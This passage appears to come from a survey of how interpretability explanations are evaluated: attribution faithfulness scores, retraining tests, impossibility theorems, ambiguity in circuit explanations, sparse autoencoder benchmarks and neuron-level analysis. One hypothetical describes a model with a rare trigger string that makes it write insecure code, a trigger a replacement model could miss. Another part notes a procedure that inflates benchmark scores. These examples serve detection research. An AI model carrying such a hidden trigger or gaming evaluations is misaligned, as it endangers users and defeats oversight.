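Sufficiency is computed on an input that keeps only the rationale, and comprehensiveness on one that deletes it. Infidelity is lower when the attributions correctly predict the size of each change in the model's output. Faithfulness correlation measures only whether larger predicted changes go with larger real ones. Doubling every attribution would leave that correlation the same but could greatly change the infidelity.

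In their view, these measures capture different quantities, so better measurement won't make them agree. An explanation such as "superb" could mean that the word was enough for the prediction or that the prediction needed it, and someone has to choose a meaning before checking whether the explanation is true. Like Miller and colleagues' similar argument about circuits, this doesn't cover every choice. What to put in place of a deleted word, for example, may be a matter of technique rather than meaning.

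### Reasons for refusing credit

The problem matters in practice because US law requires a lender that refuses someone credit to state the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 for choosing the reasons.

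The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It switches the factors one by one from the profile's values to the applicant's and records how much each switch changes the predicted risk of default. The effect of a switch can depend on which factors have already been switched, so the procedure averages each factor's effect over every possible order. This average is the factor's Shapley value, and the notice names the factors with the largest values.

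Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The procedure assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use was wrong, nothing would prompt the applicant to check it.

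Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither factor. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't offer a replacement rule. They do think the reference profile should be close to the approval threshold, because applicants need to know where they fell short of approval. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this, but their illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

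### Inputs the model never saw

All of these scores depend on running the model on altered inputs. A classifier trained on whole reviews was probably never trained on a review consisting only of the word "not", so its output for that input may be poor evidence of how it handles normal text. When deleting a word lowers the probability, the word may have mattered, or the probability may have dropped because the altered input was unlike the training data.

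Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to recognise the images was still there, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

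The same weakness makes the text scores easy to inflate, because a system that can tell a shortened text from a whole one can treat the two differently. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that raises ERASER scores without changing performance on the task. On questions about medical trials, it raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen attributions from 0.05 to 0.65. Without the procedure, attributions from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on altered inputs, scored 0.16.

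Hooker and colleagues tested attribution methods by retraining the model, a procedure they called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by attribution, replaced the top-ranked share with an average colour, and trained new classifiers from scratch, five times for each setting. If the attribution method had found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall sharply.

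Three common methods did worse on this test than a random choice of pixels: plain gradients, guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over noisy copies of the image, didn't help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad, which measures how much they vary across copies.

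Retraining has its own problems. The retrained classifier is a different model from the one that produced the attributions, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledged, and it can make up for lost pixels by using others that carry the same information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the missing pixels can themselves become a cue. If an attribution method always marks the outline of a bird, the retrained classifier can learn to recognize the bird from the shape of the blanked-out area.

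Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR favours blurry attribution maps, which is a more basic problem. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% after removing half the pixels at random and 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same area, though neither choice used any information about the model. Blurring attribution maps before removing pixels lowered average accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as an improvement under ROAR. The same happened in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a later version of the test meant to reduce such side effects. Some of the differences were small.

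Blurring can't add information about the model, because it uses only the map. It could still make a noisy map more useful by gathering scattered marks into the right area, so a better score after blurring may be deserved. But the result with rectangles shows that shape alone can produce a large gain. Shape may also help explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did best in the original ROAR tests, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry the maps are alongside the scores.

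They also gave an example in which a tool gets a better ROAR score without using any information about the model. The input is two coin flips, and the correct label is the first flip. One tool correctly names whichever coin the model relies on, which is sometimes the second. Another names the first coin for every model. This other tool gets the better score because removing the first coin always destroys the information about the label. In this example, ROAR measures which features are informative in the data, which is a fact about the world outside the model.

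In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different kind of check. As Hooker and colleagues describe it, the check randomises the model's parameters or its training labels and measures how much the attributions change. Attributions that depend on what the model has learned should change. An edge-detection filter would fail because it marks the outlines in an image without using the model. Yet in Hooker and colleagues' ROAR tests, such a filter did at least as well as plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients.

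The check can therefore detect a failure that raises a map's ROAR score. Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a map can change completely when the model's parameters change and still mark the wrong pixels.

A more recent approach is to train the model so that missing inputs are familiar to it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to reconstruct texts with some tokens masked, so researchers can use the same mask to remove words. This answers the objection more directly than retraining does, because the model being tested is the one that gave the original answer. However, it doesn't help with models trained in the usual way, and a text missing its most important words may still be unusual for a model that learned from random masks.

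### Comparing an explanation with random words

Another way to allow for the damage done by deletion is to see how much damage random choices do. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the top 20% of tokens and measure how much of the prediction survives:

share retained = [s(r) − s(∅)] / [s(x) − s(∅)]

Here s(x) is the model's score on the full text, s(r) its score with only the rationale intact, and s(∅) its score on an empty input. The test then repeats this with 50 random sets of tokens, each the same size as the rationale. The rationale's *win rate* is the share of these sets it beats, so a useless rationale should have a win rate of about 50%.

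Their example is the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a probability of 0.78. The rationale, "gorgeous" and "seductive", gives 0.72 on its own, and an empty input gives 0.50. The rationale therefore retains 0.22 of the 0.28 increase over the empty input, or 79%. If it beats 46 of the 50 random sets, its win rate is 92%.

They tested seven language models and removed words either by deleting them or by replacing them with text from other examples in the dataset, avoiding words that give away the label. The two methods differed most for Llama-3.2 on a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Attributions based on the model's attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Attributions based on gradients stayed at about 83%, so attention looked slightly better than gradients with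 deletion and far worse with replacement.

This was an extreme case. Across 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset, the median gap for attention was 1.7 points. Deletion gave a higher win rate than replacement text in two thirds of those combinations, but on long film reviews, replacement text gave the higher rate for most models. Llama-3.2, for example, scored 71.3% on the reviews with deletion and 91.8% with replacement text.

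Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between the two methods as strong evidence and disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The first is reasonable, but disagreement could also mean that the methods test different things. Replacement text can carry its own sentiment, as "slow" does in their illustration. The rationale then has to outweigh competing words, which is harder than preserving the prediction when the rationale appears alone.

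They also report win rates below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations tested with deletion, and call these explanations "anti-faithful". Explanations no better than chance would fall below 50% about half the time, so that count alone isn't alarming. Extreme cases are more telling. For GPT-2 on French text, attention had a win rate of 15.8%, which means the words it picked did much worse than random ones.

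Agreement with human judgement did not predict these scores. On the sentence task, Basu and Chakraborty compared each explanation's win rate with its overlap with the words people had marked as important. The correlation was between −0.04 and 0.04 for all three models they tested. DeYoung and colleagues had found a similar split on medical questions. Attention matched the human-marked evidence far better than gradients did (0.506 against 0.016 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but its comprehensiveness was −0.002, against 0.046 for gradients. Both comprehensiveness scores are tiny, so this result is stronger evidence against using human agreement than it is for gradients.

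### Planted cues

Researchers can plant a cue in the training data to create the known correct answer that the tests so far have lacked. For example, they could add a meaningless word to every positive review and to none of the negative ones. If adding or removing the word then flips the trained model's predictions, an attribution for those predictions should rank the word near the top.

An experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows why it is essential to check that the cue drives the predictions. To test ROAR, they made artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried any information about the label, and fitted a linear model. Judged by which features were informative, the worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative ones first, and they removed features in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall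 until all 12 were gone. They concluded that retraining exposes a bad ranking that the simpler test without retraining misses.

The formula for their data suggests another reading, that the original model was using the 12 uninformative features. All 16 features contain the same random disturbance, which is large compared with the signal. The 12 uninformative features contain almost nothing else, so a model can use them to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. A least-squares fit will generally do this and give them non-zero weights, so removing them hurts the original model. A retrained model can work without them by comparing the remaining four features with one another.

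The planted answer key therefore described the data, not the model, and ROAR would have given a tool a lower score for reporting features that the original model did use.

Basu and Chakraborty's version of a known-answer test has a related weakness. In the four cases they examined, gradients had picked out words like "a" instead of adjectives like "gorgeous", and the win rate was 0% with both ways of removing words. But they judged these explanations wrong mainly from what the words mean to people, which their own results suggest is poor evidence about the model.

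### What attributions cannot reveal

Suppose an attribution did pass every test. Someone might still want to use it to predict what the model would do if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can fail completely for methods with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on some baseline, such as a blank image or the training data.
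- It is *linear* if, whenever the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution is the same as if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

An example with one feature shows the reason for the failure. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant with an income of 50 a 0.6 chance of approval, and gives the baseline, an income of 0, a 0.2 chance. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 0.4. The chance might rise steadily with income, so that earning more would help, or it might climb to 0.8 at an income of 40 and then fall, so that earning more would hurt. The attribution is the same in both cases because it depends on what the model does at the baseline as well as near the applicant.

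Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this. Pick any behaviour near the input and any value for the attribution, and some model will have both. This holds as long as the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question and the class of models is rich enough to include certain simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Now take any rule that reads an attribution and decides between two possible behaviours, such as "rises with income" and "falls with income". Let its specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity the same for the second. Then

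specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves exactly 1. A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that raising a feature will raise the output, and a zero attribution doesn't guarantee that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that made such an inference from Shapley values near zero, concluding that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' measured survival.

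The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues gave evidence that the problem extends beyond the worst case. For a very simple family of one-feature models with a randomly chosen coefficient, they proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better than guessing on tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images. The image result is less worrying because the features were single pixels, and few people need to know the effect of changing one pixel.

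A perfect infidelity score can also mean little. Yeh and colleagues showed that when an infidelity test makes only one change, from the input to the baseline, the best possible explanations are exactly those that satisfy completeness. In the lending example, the attribution of 0.4 correctly predicts the fall from 0.6 to 0.2, so its infidelity is zero for both models, but it can't show whether a higher income would help the applicant.

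The theorem doesn't apply when the model is known to be simple enough, and most attribution methods are accurate for linear models. Gradients still reliably show the effects of sufficiently small changes. Another option is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes this and proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for whole groups can succeed.

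The most direct test is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs it takes to test whether a model is sensitive to a feature, given a limit on how steeply its output can change. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random tries are enough to detect this over 90% of the time for one feature, with no false alarms. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels where a watermark appears, it takes about 20,000 tries, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

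## Can an explanation match the outputs and still describe the wrong mechanism?

An explanation can reproduce all of a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them, because two different mechanisms can behave identically. This is the reverse of the lending example, where one attribution fitted two models that behaved in opposite ways.

The logical function XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Program 1 checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if the first condition is true and the second is false. Program 2 checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and outputs 1 if either condition is true.

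| A | B | Program 1: at least one | Program 1: both | Program 2: only A | Program 2: only B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The programs give the same output on every possible input, so no output-agreement score can distinguish them. Changing their intermediate values can. Forcing the "both" value to 0 makes program 1 output 1 when both inputs are 1 and leaves its other outputs unchanged. No single change to program 2's intermediate values has the same effect.

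### Counting the explanations of a small network

A network that has learned XOR might follow either program, or something else. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR. It was small enough for them to test every circuit. They deleted everything outside a candidate circuit, ran what was left, and called the circuit perfect if it got every answer right. They found 85 perfect circuits.

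They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, and its activation is the number of them that are 1. It can be read as an OR gate if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", or as an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. Méloux and colleagues required the gates to fit together, so that each neuron's value followed from the values of the neurons feeding into it. Even so, the perfect circuits had 536 interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in all.

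Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and using a causal-effect score to look for neurons that might carry it out. For program 1, for example, researchers can run the program on one input but substitute the "both" value from another input. They then make the matching substitution in the network's neurons and check whether the two outputs agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to neurons that passed every such check, including some for each algorithm. Interventions can therefore also fail to single out one explanation, at least when researchers test only the values that their own hypothesis mentions.

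In experiments with other logic gates, larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between an algorithm and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These counts probably overstate the problem somewhat. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right final answers, even if its raw output was far from the full network's, so a stricter comparison would eliminate some. Other circuits may differ only by a connection that hardly matters. Two explanations can also both be true if a network does the same job in two ways, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, though. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation,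 and a trained network doesn't necessarily use the simplest circuit anyway.

It is unclear how far this extends to language models. A network trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations for them, up to about four gates, and language models learn a huge number of tasks. But they are also far larger, which tends to increase the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of one bigger network, which was trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Joining any of these circuits to the intact earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should have to demonstrate it.

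### Good reconstruction, wrong features

The directions a sparse autoencoder learns can be ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose a model represents two concepts as the directions east and north, and the concepts often occur together. An autoencoder could use a single north-east direction to perfectly reconstruct the activations where both occur, even though it has no separate direction for either concept.

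Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how often this happens. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time in random amounts. They trained four autoencoder designs on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active directions. The 3,200 directions served as the answer key for this artificial data, not for the internals of a real model.

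The usual measure of reconstruction is

explained variance = 1 − E[‖x − x̂‖²] / E[‖x − E[x]‖²]

where x is an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and E an average over activations. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0.

When all 3,200 directions were equally common, three of the four designs had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered 3. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. A direction counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with a learned direction was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for every activation, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, so some activations get more than others. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter limit leaves TopK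 less room to find an alternative set of directions.

In a harder and more realistic version, some directions appeared in about one activation in 16 and others in about one in 300,000. All four autoencoder designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Autoencoders with about the same reconstruction score therefore differed roughly fivefold in how much of the true dictionary they found.

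Explained variance can still help to compare designs, even though a high score doesn't guarantee that a design has learned the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset in which some features tend to occur together. With 20 active directions, explained variance ranked the designs in the same order as the average similarity between true and learned directions did. TopK came first on both (0.897 and 0.644), and a design called Matryoshka came last (0.773 and 0.309).

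### Random baselines on real models

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared fully trained autoencoders with three handicapped versions:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the dictionary directions stay random, and only the encoder, which computes the coefficients, learns.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the pattern that activates each direction stays random apart from a threshold, and the directions learn.
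- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start out random and can move only while their cosine similarity with the starting point is at least 0.8.

If a benchmark measures whether an autoencoder has learned the model's features, these versions should do badly on it. The results below are for BatchTopK on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Sparse probing measures the accuracy of a probe that uses only the most relevant coefficient. Guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether swapping coefficients can change one attribute, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

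| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a fourth test, one language model described when each direction was active, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate that direction. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

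Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, so good benchmark scores don't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The conclusion about benchmark scores is well supported for sparse probing, where completely random directions came within 0.03 of learned ones. But the claim that the baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong. The headline comparison uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matched the autoencoders on all of them. Frozen random directions, for example, did much worse at causal editing.

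The soft-frozen decoder did best overall, but it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the decoder has plenty of room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of reaching a given feature, but their calculation only covers exact matches.

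The editing results from a later layer of Gemma and from Llama-3-8B are hard to interpret for a different reason. The score is the average of how often an edit changes the target and how often it leaves everything else alone, so an edit with no effect would get 0 for the first, 1 for the second, and 0.5 overall. Trained autoencoders scored between 0.51 and 0.53, soft-frozen ones between 0.51 and 0.52, and the other two baselines about 0.49. Because the trained autoencoders barely beat an edit with no effect, a small gap between them and random ones is not informative.

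### Which benchmarks track quality?

The probing and editing tests come from SAEBench, the benchmark suite by Karvonen and colleagues. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited six of its tests. For the tests that could run on artificial data, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and checked whether each test ranked them by how well they had recovered the true directions.

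| Test | What it measures | Rank correlation with known quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a probe that uses a few coefficients (here 4) | 0.76 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing 10 directions damages one probe and spares related ones | −0.03 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing directions cures a probe of a planted bias | 0.65 with 10 directions, −0.64 with 500 |
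| Automated descriptions | Whether a description predicts when a direction is active | Not testable on artificial data |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | Whether an edit changes one attribute and spares others | Not testable on artificial data |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the test ranks the autoencoders in the right order, and −1 that it reverses the order. Chanin found that the sixth test, a variant of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5, was the most reliable.

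Spurious correlation removal has problems even at its usual setting of 10 directions. Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from the true directions, and 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than it did. On Gemma-2-2B, when the tests removed 500 directions, scores on both this test and targeted probe perturbation fell during training, as if training made the autoencoders worse. Chanin recommends against using either test.

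Sparse probing tracked quality even though random directions scored well on the same test. Both results are possible because a test can put trained autoencoders in roughly the right order and still give a high score to one that has learned very little, especially if the dictionary is so large that some coefficient will match a concept by luck. Scores also hit a ceiling with 16 coefficients, where almost every trained autoencoder was over 99% accurate at detecting a single feature, although their known quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

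Noise is also part of the answer. Chanin ran the tests repeatedly on one autoencoder, for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B that Korznikov and colleagues used, and calculated how far apart the scores from two single runs must be to distinguish a real difference from noise. This threshold was 0.035 for sparse probing with one coefficient. The gap between learned and random directions in the table above is about 0.03, so a single run could easily miss a real difference of that size. The threshold for the overall causal-editing score was only 0.004, which makes the frozen decoder's failure on that test more convincing than its success at probing.

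Similar autoencoders are even harder to tell apart. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, only seven of 34 scores distinguished them better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction is the most repeatable measurement, but the artificial data showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct well with the wrong directions.

### Replacement models

A replacement model is a more readable network that researchers train to imitate all or part of the model under study. An autoencoder's reconstruction can stand in for one activation. A *transcoder* imitates a whole multilayer perceptron, predicting its output from its input through a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers can put such parts into the model and trace how one readable direction influences the next. Any mechanism they find this way is a mechanism of the replacement, and the original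 may not work the same way. Barez and colleagues list this "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

The imitation can contain steps that the original lacks, as when program 2 stands in for program 1. It can also leave out mechanisms, and is likely to leave out rare ones, because training reduces the average error and they contribute very little to it. In the harder dataset that Korznikov and colleagues used, a direction that appears once in 100,000 activations accounts for roughly one two-millionth of the variance, so ignoring it adds almost nothing to an autoencoder's error.

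Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain string, and the string occurs in one text in a million. A replacement model without this rule could agree with the original on 99.9999% of texts. Someone who searched the replacement thoroughly and found no such rule would have learned almost nothing about whether the original has one. To find out, they would have to test the original, for example by disabling the parts the replacement leaves out and seeing what changes.

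In practice, replacements leave out much more than one rare rule. Running GPT-4 on an autoencoder's reconstructions made it perform like a model trained with 90% less compute. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the best autoencoders of the time usually did at least as much damage. Replacing several layers at once could be worse. Bushnaq also suggested that an autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth, while raising the average loss by only a fraction of a unit.

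Researchers can restore the original outputs exactly by adding the reconstruction error back in at each layer. This guarantees a match whatever the readable part of the explanation contains, so the match is no longer evidence that the readable part is correct.

### Models that agree with one another

Outside researchers often can't look inside the models that companies sell, so they study open models and hope the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Nobody had trained these models to imitate one another, but it is tempting to substitute an open model for a closed one when their answers match.

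The main test used yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, Chlenski and colleagues recorded how strongly a model favoured one answer over the other, as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change. For each pair of models they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The median r² was 0.718 for the answers, but 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words.

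Random noise doesn't explain the sentence result, because repeating the measurements gave an r² of at least 0.913. Shuffling the effects gave 0.175. So the models were somewhat alike in which sentences they relied on, but much less than their answers suggested.

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 is easy to misread, however, because these models usually answer correctly. Their preferences therefore fall into two clusters, one for questions where the right answer is yes and one for questions where it is no. Any two competent models will show this pattern, and it raises r² even if their degrees of confidence have little in common. For yes questions, the medians were 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for deletions. For no questions, they were 0.407 and 0.429. Among questions that both models got right, the models agreed more about deletions (0.559 and 0.508) than about answers (0.214 and 0.197), although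 selecting questions this way also narrows the range of answers, which tends to lower r².

These results therefore don't show that models generally agree on answers and disagree on reasons. A high agreement score over all questions may mostly show that both models answer correctly, just as tool A could match a model by being right whenever the model was. The deletion scores measure only which parts of the input mattered, and two models could rely on the same sentence but process it differently.

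Similar internals were no better a guide to behavior. Open models spread their attention over the text in very similar ways (median r² of 0.904), but one model's attention barely predicted which deletions would affect another model (0.002).

Substitution worked best on questions where the passage contained one decisive sentence. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of questions where Qwen's own answer depended most on one sentence, it picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple word-matching rule and 29% for guessing. On the other questions, it was right 47% of the time.

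A model can also predict the world accurately without sharing its mechanism. One program might predict tides from the positions of the moon and sun, and another from the rhythm of past tides. Both could be accurate. The second program's forecast depends on last week's high tides, so a faithful explanation would include them, even though they don't cause the next tides. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that improving accuracy or faithfulness cannot close this gap between model and world. Accuracy compares the model with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model, so neither examines how the phenomenon itself works. Scientists can use such explanations as hypotheses, but they need outside theory or experiments to confirm them.

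### Neurons or learned features?

Researchers can avoid the problems of replacement models by studying the original model's own parts. A neuron in a multilayer perceptron computes a number, and the layer adds that number times a fixed vector to the running total. Unlike a direction in a learned dictionary, the neuron is certainly part of the model's computation.

Researchers moved away from neurons because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. If so, the combinations are the real units, and researchers have to learn them from data. In an early test on a small language model, a human rater found features learned this way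 much easier to interpret than neurons, without knowing which were which.

Several researchers reopened the question in 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. Much of that evidence came from the image model InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the model's architecture and weak tools, and says that ordinary improvements to the architecture make 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that neurons in language models are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, which removes one reason to prefer the features.

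The most detailed case came in November 2026 from the interpretability company Goodfire. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and reported three findings:

- Disabling the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest.
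- Short descriptions, written by AI agents, predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. Simulating strong activations from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from disabling the neuron.

A neuron may seem to mix unrelated concepts partly because we look only at what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

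Using neurons removes one source of ambiguity, the choice of dictionary, but not the others. Méloux and colleagues interpreted their networks neuron by neuron and still found tens of thousands of explanations for XOR. The first of the Goodfire findings also has the same weakness as the evidence for replacement models. A 2.9% rise in average loss shows that the weak activations matter little on typical text, but a rare mechanism could depend on them entirely. In a reply to Goodfire, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) made the related point that the researchers' choice of prompts matters, because people want interpretability partly to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations.

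Whoever plants the mechanisms in a test can decide in advance whether neurons or learned features will win. Korznikov and colleagues built their activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, so the right answer had to be a large dictionary. A test model in which each step belongs to a particular neuron would favour neurons. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary model and allow neurons and features the same number of units and the same length of description. It would then test how well each predicts what the model does on unfamiliar inputs and after somebody changes it. If neurons predicted as well as learned features, there would be little reason to train a dictionary. If features did better even for rare behaviours, that would be good evidence that the model computes with combinations of neurons.

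Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Since neurons need no extra training, these results are a good reason to use them, but they are weaker evidence that neurons are the right units.

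Perhaps neither side is right about the whole model. Inside a multilayer perceptron, the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which is a reason to treat individual neurons as units. The running total that the layers add to has no such step, so there is no obvious reason to treat its individual coordinates that way.

### When several explanations will do

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a unique explanation may not be necessary. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make identical predictions, so physicists can use either to calculate an orbit. Likewise, someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's answers can use any of the 45,543 interpreted circuits.

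Many safety researchers have practical goals of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into interpretable components to work likely to help with safety within 18 months. An investigator who wants to know whether a model recognised that it was breaking a rule may not care whether the answer comes from neurons or learned features, provided both give the same one.

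The reply is sound as long as the explanations agree on every question people will ask. For XOR's outputs, anyone can check this by trying all four inputs. For a language model, the explanations may agree on all the test prompts and differ on other prompts. The original indirect-object circuit and Zhang and colleagues' extended version gave nearly the same answers where GPT-2 small was right, but the extended version reproduced five times as many of its mistakes. Relying on this agreement is even riskier for questions about changing a model, since programs 1 and 2 agree on every input but respond differently to every repair.

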